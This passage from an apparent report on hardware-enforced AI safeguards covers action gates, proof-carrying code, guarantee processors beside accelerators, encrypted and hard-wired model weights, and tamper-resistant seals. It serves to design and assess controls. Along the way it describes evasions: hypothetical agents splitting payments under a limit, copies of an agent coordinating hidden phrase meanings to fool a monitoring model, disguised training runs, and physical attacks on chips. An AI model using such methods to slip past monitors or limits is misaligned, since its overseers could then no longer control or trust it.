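The care robot's chip is a gate on actions, much like the provable contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro propose for robots and drones. Each command goes through four steps:

1. The planner sends a proposed command, such as "close the gripper with 30 newtons".
2. The gate reads its own force and distance sensors. They need a direct connection to the gate, because a planner that supplied the readings could supply false ones.
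3. The gate tests the command against its rules.
4. If the command passes, the gate sends it on to the motors. If it fails, the gate hands the arm to a fallback controller, a small program that knows only a few safe moves.

Only the gate, its sensors and the fallback need to be trustworthy, and all of them can be simple enough to test thoroughly.

Comparing a few readings with a few limits takes microseconds, so the force rule barely slows the robot. But in the stopping example from the previous section, the arm and the man approach each other at up to 2.1 meters per second, so every extra 0.1 seconds of checking adds 0.21 meters to the gap at which the arm must start braking. A classifier that needs 0.2 seconds to process a camera image would increase that gap from 0.72 to 1.14 meters, and in a small bedroom the robot would then spend much of the day standing still.

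The gate can stop any movement as long as it is the only route to the motors. But an owner could bypass the sealed chip, without tampering with it, by wiring a cheap controller to the motors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, raise the same problem for military drones. A chip in the drone could attest to the constraints on its behavior, but they consider it very difficult to ensure that nobody replaces the chip once a conflict starts. A partial remedy for the robot is to make the motors' control circuits accept only commands that the gate has signed, so that the owner has to replace those circuits too.

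The purchasing agent has only a few ways to do something irreversible, and the gate can be placed at those points. Suppose a sealed chip holds the key that signs the company's payments, and the agent can only propose them. The chip looks up the supplier on a signed list, adds the amount to the day's total, and signs only if the supplier is listed and the total is within the limit. Without the running total, the agent could split a forbidden payment of $90,000 into ten of $9,000. The bank ignores unsigned payments, so moving the agent to another computer doesn't get around the gate. Emails are harder to check because the chip can check the address, but a classifier or a person has to judge whether the text misleads the supplier.

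Updating this kind of gate requires sending it a new signed file of limits, with no change to the planner. The gate's main weakness is that it checks only the agent's actions. If the purchasing agent spends a night working out how to break into a supplier's computers, the gate has nothing to test until the agent tries to send a message.

### A gate on programs

A gate on programs controls whether software may start and does nothing after that. The usual version is the start-up signature check described in the first section. It delays the start slightly but adds no overhead while the program runs. An update only needs a new signature, but the gate is reliable only if the signer is.

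Proof-carrying code doesn't need a signer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed it for operating systems that have to run code from untrusted sources in the kernel, the innermost part, where a faulty program can damage everything else. The system publishes a safety policy, and the programmer attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. When the program arrives, the system works out from the code what statement must be true for the code to be safe, then checks that the proof proves that exact statement. A dishonest programmer therefore can't substitute a proof of something easier. If someone alters the code on the way, the check will almost always fail, and any altered code that still passes is safe under the policy.

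Their small example concerns a record of two words in the system's memory, a tag at address *a* and a data word at address *a* + 8. A user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The system promises the program:

can-read(*a*) and can-read(*a* + 8) and (if tag ≠ 0, then can-write(*a* + 8))

The user wants to add 1 to the data word where that is allowed. The program reads the data, reads the tag, adds 1 to its copy of the data, jumps to the end if the tag is 0, and otherwise writes the copy back. The system goes through these instructions from last to first. Each read adds a can-read condition, each write adds a can-write condition, and the jump puts an "if" in front of whatever it can skip. The program is safe if this holds:

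can-read(*a* + 8) and can-read(*a*) and (if tag ≠ 0, then can-write(*a* + 8))

The promise includes every part of this, so the proof is short. If the user deletes the jump, the last condition becomes plain can-write(*a* + 8), which doesn't follow from the promise when the tag is 0. No valid proof exists, so the system rejects the program.

The checker was about five pages long and took 1.4 milliseconds on a 1990s workstation to check the proof of the correct version. Necula and Lee also wrote four packet filters, small programs that pick out network traffic, with between 8 and 47 instructions each. The system checked each proof in under 2.5 milliseconds, and the filters ran about ten times faster than the standard kind, which an interpreter checks at every step. Producing proofs was the hard part, and Necula and Lee called automating it one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Necula's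 *Proof-Carrying Code* later set out the method for host systems in general.

Linux's eBPF system is a program gate in everyday use. It lets users load small programs into the kernel after a verifier has examined them. No proof comes with the program, so the verifier has to establish that the program is safe, and it sometimes fails. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes safe programs that the verifier rejects because it cannot follow the code, even though the programmer had good reason to think it was safe. The verifier also grew from about 7,300 lines of code in March 2019 to about 17,900 in April 2023. That is a lot of code to seal into a chip without being sure it is correct, which is a good argument for having the programmer supply the proof.

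This method is poorly suited to an AI agent. The code that runs a large neural network is short and repetitive, and one could prove that it stays within its own memory. But the code is the same whether the model behaves honestly or commits fraud, because the difference lies in billions of weights. A proof about the weights requires an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has written "does not defraud suppliers" in a form that a proof checker accepts. The network's size is also a problem. In the simplest networks each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Some methods skip most of these cases, and they work for small networks and narrow questions, such as whether a slight change to a picture can change its label.

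AI has made proofs easier to find, which reduces the obstacle that held up Necula and Lee, but it doesn't supply the missing statement of what to prove. Nobody appears to have rewritten a leading agent as provable code, as Tegmark and Omohundro hope to do. A more modest use of proofs, available sooner, is to verify the software around the model, which is ordinary code that passes the model's outputs to email and payment systems. A proof could show that this software never sends a payment without first calling the checker, whatever the model outputs. The proof gate would then guarantee that every payment goes through the action gate.

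### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

A guarantee processor monitors the computation while it runs. The most detailed designs are in the 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, prefer a version in which all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through an "interlock", where the guarantee processor can read and block them. The accelerator can then remain a black box, so its maker has to reveal less about the design.

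In one version, the check has these steps:

1. The developer declares each operation, such as "multiply these two matrices", before or while the accelerator performs it.
2. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results and compares them with what the accelerator returned.
3. It builds up a record of what was computed from what, and tests the record against its rules.
4. If a rule fails, the interlock stops passing data.

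The sample can be small. Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor strong enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If a developer falsifies 1,000 results, and each has an independent 1 in 192 chance of being checked, the chance that the processor misses them all is (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), lists the rules its backers had in mind, including caps on the total computing and data used in a training run, a license requirement for computations above a certain size, and mandatory standard tests during large training runs. Petrie and colleagues add limits on location and on how many chips may work together.

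Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data that leaves the seal. Petrie and Aarne estimate, to within an order of magnitude, that on an Nvidia H100, encrypting traffic to the rest of the server would need about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, traffic to neighboring accelerators about 3 percent, and traffic to the chip's own memory about 11 percent. They guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent in normal circumstances and 5 percent if regulation required it. By these estimates, the memory should go inside the seal, where it needs no encryption, unless dedicated circuits make encryption much more efficient.

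Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation was run correctly without revealing its data. They need no special hardware but would cost far more than using it, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes them as "egregiously expensive" for AI.

An update to the guarantee processor's rules needs signatures from *k* of *n* named parties. If *n* = 7 and *k* = 5, the processor installs the update once it has valid signatures from five of the seven parties. Petrie and Aarne would let small changes, such as moving a limit within a set range, pass with fewer signatures than a new rule. An update can also change who gets to sign the next one, so whoever controls one update may control all the later ones.

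Petrie and Aarne's figures suggest it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to design guarantee processors into new accelerators and for those accelerators to replace older ones at the frontier. Replacing the network card would be quicker, because it already sits on the path between servers and often encrypts traffic, though it can monitor less than a processor on the chip could. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find a similar tradeoff. Features inside the chip give the clearest view but depend on suppliers that a rival state may not trust, whereas separate devices that tap the connections could be added to existing chips.

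The 2024 memo expresses hope for compelling prototypes of complete chips by the end of 2025. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in April 2025 measured power use, which falls far short of reading the data path.

### Arithmetic and meaning

Suppose the purchasing agent writes two payment orders, one for printer paper and one to a supplier it has invented. The accelerator runs the same program with the same weights for both, and if the orders are equally long, it does the same number of multiplications. Only the values in the matrices differ. A guarantee processor can confirm that every multiplication was correct without detecting that the second order was a theft.

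Petrie and colleagues conclude that fully automatic checking on the device looks unlikely to be feasible, partly because a chip cannot observe malicious intent. Their example is an AI system that searches software for security holes, which runs the same computation whether the user plans to repair the holes or exploit them. This conclusion departs from David "davidad" Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG, a chip that enforces an agreed set of rules with no outside help. Baker and colleagues, who study rules on large-scale computing, likewise leave open which technical rules would achieve the policy aim.

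One way to close the gap is to add a second model that reads what the first one writes. Language models output numbers that stand for pieces of words, and a guarantee processor that has the mapping can turn them back into text. Petrie and Aarne suggest running a language model locally to inspect logs for disguised workloads, either on the monitored hardware or on separate secure hardware. The same arrangement could inspect an agent's messages, but it would bring back the error rates of classifiers, and the agent could try to fool the second model. For example, two copies of an agent might agree on hidden meanings for harmless-looking phrases, and the second model would see only the harmless meanings.

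The alternative is to check when the agent acts. A bank needs the payee, amount and date of a payment in a fixed format, so the agent has to fill in those fields before any money moves, however it reasoned. This makes the point of action a much better place than the accelerator to check rules about amounts and payees. It is a poor place to check for harmful information, such as instructions for a weapon, because the harm is done once the text is out. For that, the best a chip can do is probably to run a second model that reads the text before it is released.

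### Agents spread over many chips

A large agent doesn't fit on one accelerator. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, more than the combined memory of twelve 80-gigabyte H100s, so the model is split across a chain of chips. Only the chips at the start and end of the chain handle data that corresponds to words. A guarantee processor on a chip in the middle sees intermediate values that mean nothing without the rest of the model, so a second model that checks the agent has to sit where the text comes out.

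Even a simple count of operations can go wrong when chips exchange results. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip keeps a single total, B's total of 3,000 already includes A's 2,000. A then adds its 2,000 again and reports 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed and attach the whole list to the data it sends. For each chip, the receiver keeps the larger of its own figure and the incoming one, so no operation is counted twice. A list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

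A developer could still disguise the result of one training run as outside data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying unexplained data. If the chips stop a run at 10²⁶ operations and large inputs are delayed by three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations takes ten runs and more than two years of delays.

If each of 100,000 accelerators keeps a more detailed log, at 10 kilobytes a second, the combined log grows by a gigabyte every second, so no single guarantee processor could hold it for long. Baker and colleagues still list proving from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the workload its owner declared as an open problem.

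An agent can also spread across several chips by making copies of itself. If a company runs 50 purchasing agents on 50 servers, and each server's chip enforces a daily limit of $10,000, the agents can together spend $500,000 a day. The limit has to be enforced at a point that all the payments pass through, which is another reason to put the payment key in one gate, or in a few gates that share a running total.

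### Weights that only approved devices can decrypt

Copying is less of a threat if the copy won't run. The developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to devices that have shown, by attestation, that they are genuine and are running the required safeguards. The steps would be roughly these:

1. A device asks for the model and sends an attestation, as in the start-up check.
2. If the device and its safeguards are on the developer's approved list, the developer's server encrypts the model's key with the device's public key, so that only that device can open it.
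3. The device decrypts the weights inside its seal and runs the model.
4. If the operator removes a safeguard, such as a filter on the agent's messages, the hash changes and the device no longer qualifies for the key.

The check identifies the device making the request and the software it is running, but it doesn't monitor what the agent does later. It can stop a thief from using a stolen file, and an operator from running the model without its filter. It therefore works well with classifier rules, since a filter does little good if the operator can switch it off. Most of the slowdown comes from the encryption described above, and the rest from loading the model. At 128 gigabytes a second, which is about what Petrie and Aarne give for an H100's link to the rest of its server, loading a terabyte takes around eight seconds.

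Petrie and colleagues think this placement could let a developer supply a powerful model to users in other countries while preventing them from copying it or removing its safeguards. They consider it one of the few ways controls on chips could govern a model's everyday use as well as its training. IFP makes a commercial case for it, in which chips and models are exported together and the models cannot run on other hardware.

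Encryption stops protecting a model once someone extracts the decrypted weights from a single device. The model will then run on any suitable chip, and no later update can recall it. Encryption also does nothing for models whose developers have already published the weights. The developer can update the safeguards by changing the approved list, but a device that already has the key and never reconnects will keep using the old ones. Expiring permissions, covered in a later section, are meant to deal with this.

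### Weights fixed in the silicon

The most permanent option is to build the model into the chip. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, announced such a chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It stores the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta published in 2024, in its wiring instead of in rewritable memory. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes it as a technology demonstrator with around 53 billion transistors. Taalas says it produces almost 17,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for one user. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) adds that a second chip, HC2, is meant for models with about 20 billion weights. The chipmaker AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas.

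The announcements focus on speed and power consumption and don't present the chip as a safety device, but it has properties that would be useful to a licensing body. Nobody can load a different model onto a finished chip, and every chip from the same design has the same base weights, so examiners could test a few and learn about the rest. Fixing the weights also doesn't slow the chip down, unlike every other placement of the check.

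Fixed weights do not mean fixed behavior, however. Taalas left two things adjustable: the amount of text the model can take into account at once, and low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for fine-tuning. If *W* is one of the model's fixed matrices and *x* is its input, the chip with an adapter computes

*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*

where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices in ordinary rewritable memory. For a *W* of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers against *W*'s 16.8 million, or less than 1 percent. That can be enough to change how a model responds, including whether it refuses harmful requests. A chip meant to enforce values would have to demand a signature on every adapter or accept none.

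Even without an adapter, a persuasive or malicious prompt works on wired-in weights as well as on any others. The examiners would also have to test the chip itself rather than the published model. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, quotes Taalas's description of the weights as "aggressively quantized", meaning that the company rounded them to 3 or 6 bits each to fit. Rounding can change a model's answers, so a safety test of the original doesn't fully apply to the chip.

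An update requires a new chip. According to CBINEWS, Taalas has to change only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for a new model, and needs about two months to prepare the new design for manufacture. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* describes that short cycle as part of what AMD is paying for. Two months is fast for a chip but very slow for a safety fix, especially as someone then has to open every care robot and replace the part.

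Fixed weights may suit the checker better than the agent. A checker does one narrow job for years, and its owner's main concern is that nobody retrains it. At 17,000 tokens a second, a verdict of 20 tokens would take about 1.2 milliseconds, plus the time to read the message. But attackers have unlimited time to practice against a checker that never changes, and a wording that gets past it will work on every chip until the maker replaces them.

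### Matching rules to places

The table applies these placements to rules for the two invented agents.

| Rule | Where to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper may not squeeze a person with more than a set force | Gate on actions | The owner can rewire the motors |
| The robot runs only a planner that passed its tests | Gate on programs, by signature | The tests may have missed something |
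| The robot may not close a door on a man who wants to leave | Gate on actions with a classifier, once per door | The classifier misreads him |
| The purchasing agent pays only listed suppliers, up to a daily total | Gate on actions that holds the payment key | A fraudulent supplier gets onto the list |
| The agent runs only with its message filter on | Encrypted weights | One leaked copy runs anywhere |
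| The agent may not mislead suppliers by email | Second model at the message exit | The agent learns to write around it |
| Nobody uses the data center for an unlicensed training run | Guarantee processor | Results of one run enter the next as outside data |

Physical limits should be checked at the gate on actions, where the sensor readings are available. Signed facts can be checked almost anywhere, since any chip can verify a signature, and checking them at the earliest convenient point usually takes the fewest resources. A classifier has to run where its input, such as a camera image or a finished email, is still readable, and it needs a second mechanism to prevent anyone from switching it off. Hardware can't check an open-ended value at any point until someone has turned it into one of the other kinds of rule.

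The care robot therefore needs a gate on its motors and a signature check at start-up. A guarantee processor would add little, because the family fears harm from the arm, which the gate already controls.

For the purchasing agent, the first step is a gate that holds the payment key. It could use existing accelerators and would not require anyone to interpret a matrix. The next step is to encrypt the weights, mainly to ensure that the message filter stays on. The guarantee processor is the most ambitious of the five to engineer and does the least to stop this agent from cheating a supplier. It is most useful for checking how much computing someone is doing across a whole data center, and on whose authority.

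## Making the chip resist tampering

All these checks work only if nobody can open the chip and change it. An attacker may own the device and spend months attacking it, and no seal holds against every such attacker. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the means to break in, and tamper-resistant if breaking in costs more than some attackers can pay. A tamper-evident device shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responding device detects an intrusion and responds automatically, usually by erasing its keys.

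### The layers of a seal

Much of what engineers know about seals comes from banking. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, traces the history of the hardware security module, a small computer that sits in a metal case and protects bank customers' PINs. In the earliest modules, opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. Attackers could cut through the case, so makers added light sensors and tilt switches. A dishonest maintenance engineer could still disable these sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better makers had moved batteries and other serviceable parts away from the core and set the core in hard, opaque epoxy.

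IBM's 4758, the leading module of the early 2000s, added a plastic sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors around its metal shield. Anderson and his students worked on it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware, though they found flaws in the banking software that most of its owners ran.

The seal mainly protects a secret key. Some makers write the key into tiny fuses at the factory, where it survives without power but forms a physical pattern that someone with the right microscope might read. Others keep it in battery-powered memory, which can be erased quickly but also loses the key if the battery runs out.

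A chip with a physically unclonable function (PUF) computes its key instead of storing it. Manufacturing makes each copy of a circuit slightly different, and the chip measures these differences to compute the key. The most useful version for a seal measures a conducting mesh in the enclosure wall. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer compute the right key. This design needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne note that computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest computing the key when the device is switched on, then using the same mesh as an alarm. The more common kind of PUF, which measures memory cells inside the chip, hides the key but does not protect the rest of the device.

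The other layers depend on the kind of attack:

- **Opening the package.** A mesh runs through the wall in tracks so close together that a drill should break one. A circuit monitors the mesh's resistance or capacitance and raises the alarm if it changes. Some chips have another mesh on the silicon itself. Radio waves inside the enclosure can also reveal an intrusion, because a foreign object changes how they reflect, but tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had used only metal probes.
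- **Inducing faults.** An attacker may leave the wall intact and disturb the chip for an instant, hoping that it skips a step such as a signature check. Sensors for voltage, clock speed, light, temperature and radiation can detect this, and the chip can repeat its important checks and compare the results. The temperature sensor also protects the erasure of keys, because memory holds its contents longer in the cold.
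- **Reading leaked signals.** A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it handles, which can give away a key. The 4758 had solid aluminum shielding and a filter on its power supply. The shield was inside the mesh, so nobody could cut a slot in it without setting off the alarm.
- **Replacing parts.** Someone may swap a sensor or a memory chip for one that ignores the rules. Makers can pair components so that each checks the others' identities and stops working if one has changed.

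When a sensor detects an intrusion, the chip usually overwrites its keys, a step that security standards call zeroization. The chip can then no longer sign attestations or decrypt a model, but its circuits still work. That may be enough for an attacker who wants an unrestricted accelerator and not its secrets. To prevent this, the maker can encrypt the firmware so that the chip won't run without its key, but Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee could leak a decrypted copy that would work on every chip.

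They therefore also consider destroying the chip. Makers could add charged capacitors to existing designs to destroy the chip with excess voltage. Antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage joins permanently, could disable the chip at thousands of points at once, but makers would have to design them in from the start. The conference talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reported destroying GPUs with explosives in tests, but left permits, transport and safe containment to be worked out. Those problems make explosives a poor choice for a data center and an even worse one for a care robot.

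### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3, published by the standards agency NIST, is the US government's standard for modules that hold cryptographic keys. It has four levels of increasing security, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it. The table combines the main requirements from overviews by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) and by Corsec (*FIPS 140-3*).

| Level | Physical security | Other requirements |
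|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | At least one approved algorithm or security function |
| 2 | Opaque cover that shows tampering | Operators log in by role |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, with detection and response when someone opens a cover or door | Operators log in as individuals |
| 4 | Detection of and response to tampering, including attacks through the environment, such as abnormal voltage or temperature | Operators log in with more than one proof of identity |

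The previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, whose wording DataLocker reproduces, is more specific about the top level. A Level 4 module must be very likely to detect penetration from any direction, and must then erase its unencrypted keys immediately. The standard also describes these modules as useful in "physically unprotected environments", and a private home is one.

The gap between Level 3 and Level 4 is large because IBM's engineers originally proposed six levels, and the US standard adopted only the first three and the sixth, which became Level 4. According to *Tamper Resistance*, experts could often break into Level 3 devices easily, while many of the better commercial products were designed to fall somewhere between Levels 3 and 4. A buyer can't tell from a "Level 3" rating alone whether a device is one of these better products or one that experts could easily break into.

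Most products that reach Level 4 are small modules that banks and governments use to protect keys. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. One of them, the ENFORCER SRX1, comes fairly close to a sealed AI server. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes it as the first "cloud-ready server" certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2.

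Under NIST's transition rules, however, modules certified to the older version, FIPS 140-2, go on a historical list after September 21, 2026, and government agencies may then use them only in existing systems. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for IBM's 4770 module, had that end date. Makers have been moving to the new version, FIPS 140-3. Utimaco, for example, has a Level 3 validation for a current module (Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*).

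Even Level 4 may not be enough for the most valuable AI models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that FIPS 140-3 does not explicitly cover nation-state attackers, and calls for a stricter specification for hardware that holds such models.

### Why accelerators are harder to seal

A bank's module can sit in a block of epoxy for years because it does little work and gives off little heat. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to get that heat through the wall. The wall can run between the chip and its cooler if it is very thin and conducts heat very well. It can also enclose the cooler, but then air or liquid has to get in and out. They suggest passing air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, and using radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. A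 liquid-cooled chip could have a closed loop of coolant inside the wall that transfers heat to a separate loop outside.

The power supply also causes difficulties. A filter that hides leaked signals has to carry the chip's whole current, so an accelerator would probably need a much bulkier one than a bank's module does. An accelerator's voltage and temperature also change quickly as jobs start and stop, so designers may have to make the alarms less sensitive. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power smart cards and microcontrollers, so it is unclear how well its methods would work on accelerators.

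Fast links have been a serious obstacle because an accelerator constantly exchanges data with its neighbors through the wall of its enclosure, but that obstacle is shrinking. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The seal is still needed with encrypted links. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the confidential-computing features of GPUs are not meant to withstand advanced attackers with physical access, who could potentially extract the keys.

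Most of an accelerator's memory is in separate stacks beside the processor. Putting this memory inside the seal avoids the overhead of encryption, but the seal then has to cover several pieces of silicon and the connections between them. O'Gara and colleagues worry that someone could take such an assembly apart and rebuild it without breaking into any single chip.

Repair may be the most awkward problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) uses figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 accelerators has about 48 failures a day. A single sealed accelerator would fail about once every 5.7 years, which its owner could tolerate, but a sealed rack of 72 would have a failure about every 29 days. Some of these failures probably need only a restart, but the rest require a technician to open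 the rack, which gives the technician regular chances to tamper with it.

The size of the enclosure is therefore a compromise. Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to design, because they don't have to fit closely around one model of accelerator. But a larger wall has more room for flaws, and one break-in gives access to everything inside. They suggest including spare accelerators so that the rack can keep running after a few fail. Spares suit Nvidia's racks, where the chips connect through central switches. They are harder to use with Google's chips, which connect in a grid, because one dead chip blocks the routes that pass through it.

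### What researchers propose, and what exists

The design from Petrie and colleagues puts the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor in one enclosure. If someone tampers with it, the enclosure erases the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs attestations. It can also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses. The detection and response circuits are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Otherwise, a hacker or a hostile government could destroy a whole country's accelerators with one message.

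O'Gara and colleagues propose using several kinds of sensors that check and trigger one another, so that an attacker can't study and defeat them one at a time. They also want the alarms to have power during shipping, when a chip would otherwise be unprotected. The on-chip locks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* could back up an enclosure with these sensors.

Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with something simpler, which is adapting existing tamper-evident seals, locks and cameras to data centers. They estimate that this would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and produce results that operators could use in one to three years. They are less hopeful about stopping states by physical means alone, because they think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per break-in that outsiders don't know. That cost matters as much as whether a break-in is possible. An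 attack that costs $1 million per chip would be too expensive for freeing 10,000 accelerators but could be worth paying for to steal one model.

Baker and colleagues listed both tamper-proof server enclosures and tamper protection on the chip as open engineering problems in 2025. A year later, *AI Security Priorities* still described a tamper-resistant GPU module as a goal. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, the same range that CNAS gave in 2024, so completion does not seem much closer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect models even under physical attack, but also for shielded racks in a building with controlled entrances. In a data center, the building's security can compensate for some weaknesses in the chip's own seal.

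There are a few early products and experiments. In a job notice, jonathan h describes TamperSec, a start-up that develops enclosures to detect tampering with AI hardware. Tee and Happel instead tried to recognize individual GPUs by their manufacturing variations, which might expose a chip that uses another chip's stolen key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of the GPUs in small tests. But apparently no one has published a test in which outside experts attacked a sealed accelerator running at full power, which would be far better evidence of tamper resistance than any of these designs.

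### Inspection or self-disabling

A tamper-evident seal is cheap and can't destroy a chip by accident, but it works only if someone inspects it. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for a security module, explains that the epoxy on the inner circuit would count as tamper-evident if anyone could inspect it. The outer case hides the epoxy, so the evidence has to come from a seal on the case.

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If they check *n* chips at random and a fraction *p* of the fleet shows signs of tampering, their chance of finding at least one is about

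1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attacker has opened 1,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95 percent chance of finding an opened one, assuming they recognize the signs. If the attacker has opened only 10, the chance falls to 3 percent. Inspection is therefore a good way to catch an operator who frees a large part of a data center for forbidden work, but it does little to protect a model's weights, since one opened chip may be enough to steal them.

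A self-disabling chip needs no inspector, but accidents sometimes trigger it. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, a false-trigger rate of 0.1 percent a year would destroy 100 chips a year, worth $3 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The same fleet would have about 17,500 ordinary hardware failures a year at the rate given above, so the operator might hardly notice another 100. But if only five real intrusions happened that year, about 95 percent of the triggers would be false, and the owners of the chips destroyed by those false triggers would want compensation.

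The calculation treats the accidents as independent, which is optimistic, because a power surge, a failed cooling system or a bad batch of sensors could trigger thousands of chips at once. Shipping is another risk. *Tamper Resistance* notes that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, enough to set off some temperature alarms, and Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. Even if the average rate were 0.1 percent, an operator could lose a whole delivery because the chips erased themselves in transit.

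Erasing keys is a reasonable compromise, because an authorized technician can examine the chip and install new ones. Whether it is enough depends on what the rule protects. If a chip holds the purchasing agent's payment key, erasing the key ends the agent's power to pay, so nothing needs to be destroyed. Erasure also protects encrypted weights if it happens before the attacker reaches them. It is weaker against an operator who wants to use the accelerator for a forbidden training run, because the arithmetic circuits are still useful without the keys.

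For most data centers, the best combination is probably tamper-evident seals, random inspections and automatic erasure of keys. Permanently disabling a chip in response to tampering makes sense mainly where the operator might expel the inspectors, because seals deter tampering only if someone checks them. Even there, disabling should require signals from more than one sensor, which makes accidents less likely but makes it slightly easier for an attacker to avoid triggering it.

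### A seal for the care robot

The care robot's seal has to respond to tampering by itself, because the robot can't rely on inspection. It has to do this for perhaps eight years in a home, despite falls, spills and cold. The gate on the robot's motors is much easier to seal than an accelerator because it gives off little heat and can keep its memory on the same chip. The maker could set the gate in epoxy behind a mesh, much like a bank's module. The planner's larger processor could stay outside the sealed enclosure, because the gate checks its commands. However, this would weaken the protection for the rule that the robot runs only a tested planner.

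Some suitable parts already exist. Cox (2026), in *Axelera AI Integrates Kudelski Secure Enclave into Europa Edge AI Platform*, reports that a new AI processor for robots and other uses has a built-in security block rated AVA_VAN.3. That is the third of five grades of resistance to attack in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The block would probably stop a family with a downloaded tool, but a company that pays a skilled engineer might get through. Silicon Labs offers tamper detection that can permanently disable the device.

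Permanently disabling the chip would be a mistake here. Among 100,000 robots, the same 0.1 percent rate would disable 100 a year, and homes may well be harsher on sensors than data centers are. If each robot spends 20 minutes a day lifting someone, between one and two of those shutdowns a year would happen during a lift. The true number could be higher, since a jolt during a lift might set off a sensor.

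A safer response would go in this order:

1. The gate erases its secret keys within milliseconds and stops accepting commands from the planner.
2. The fallback controller, which needs no secret keys, lowers the man onto the bed and opens the gripper.
3. The robot stops moving and calls for help over a separate connection.
4. A technician examines the robot and, if nobody has tampered with it, installs new keys.

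The fallback needs its own wired connection to the motors, inside the seal, and it must accept no commands from outside. Otherwise an attacker could trigger the alarm and use the fallback to bypass the gate. The signature check suggested earlier for the motors' control circuits should exempt only the fallback's few fixed moves, so that erasing the keys leaves the robot unusable for anything else.

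The alarm also has to work when the robot is switched off. A backup battery would need replacing during the robot's life, so it should be outside the core, where a technician can reach it without breaking the seal. The core would then need enough reserve power to keep the alarm working during the change. A PUF in the enclosure would remove the need for a battery, because the robot would check its seal each time it started. The robot could also send the maker regular signed messages that all is well, and a long silence would prompt a phone call or a visit. Some visits would find only a broken internet router, but they would still be worthwhile because the robot is unlikely to be inspected any other way.

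## How sealed and restricted chips have been defeated

The best evidence on how a sealed accelerator might fail comes from chips that enforced other rules on their owners or operators. A stronger enclosure would have helped in the cases where attackers broke the seal, but not in those where they exploited a mistake in the chip's messages, keys or software.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993, is probably the closest precedent for a sealed chip that enforces someone else's rule on its owner. It encrypted telephone calls with a strong cipher but let police with a wiretap warrant decrypt them.

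Blaze (2011) recounts the origin of the Clipper chip in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones, and the government worried that criminals would use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an encryption system that let government wiretappers decrypt calls, and AT&T agreed to build its device around the new chip. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. Manufacturers could also freely export products containing the chip, whereas other strong encryption counted as a munition.

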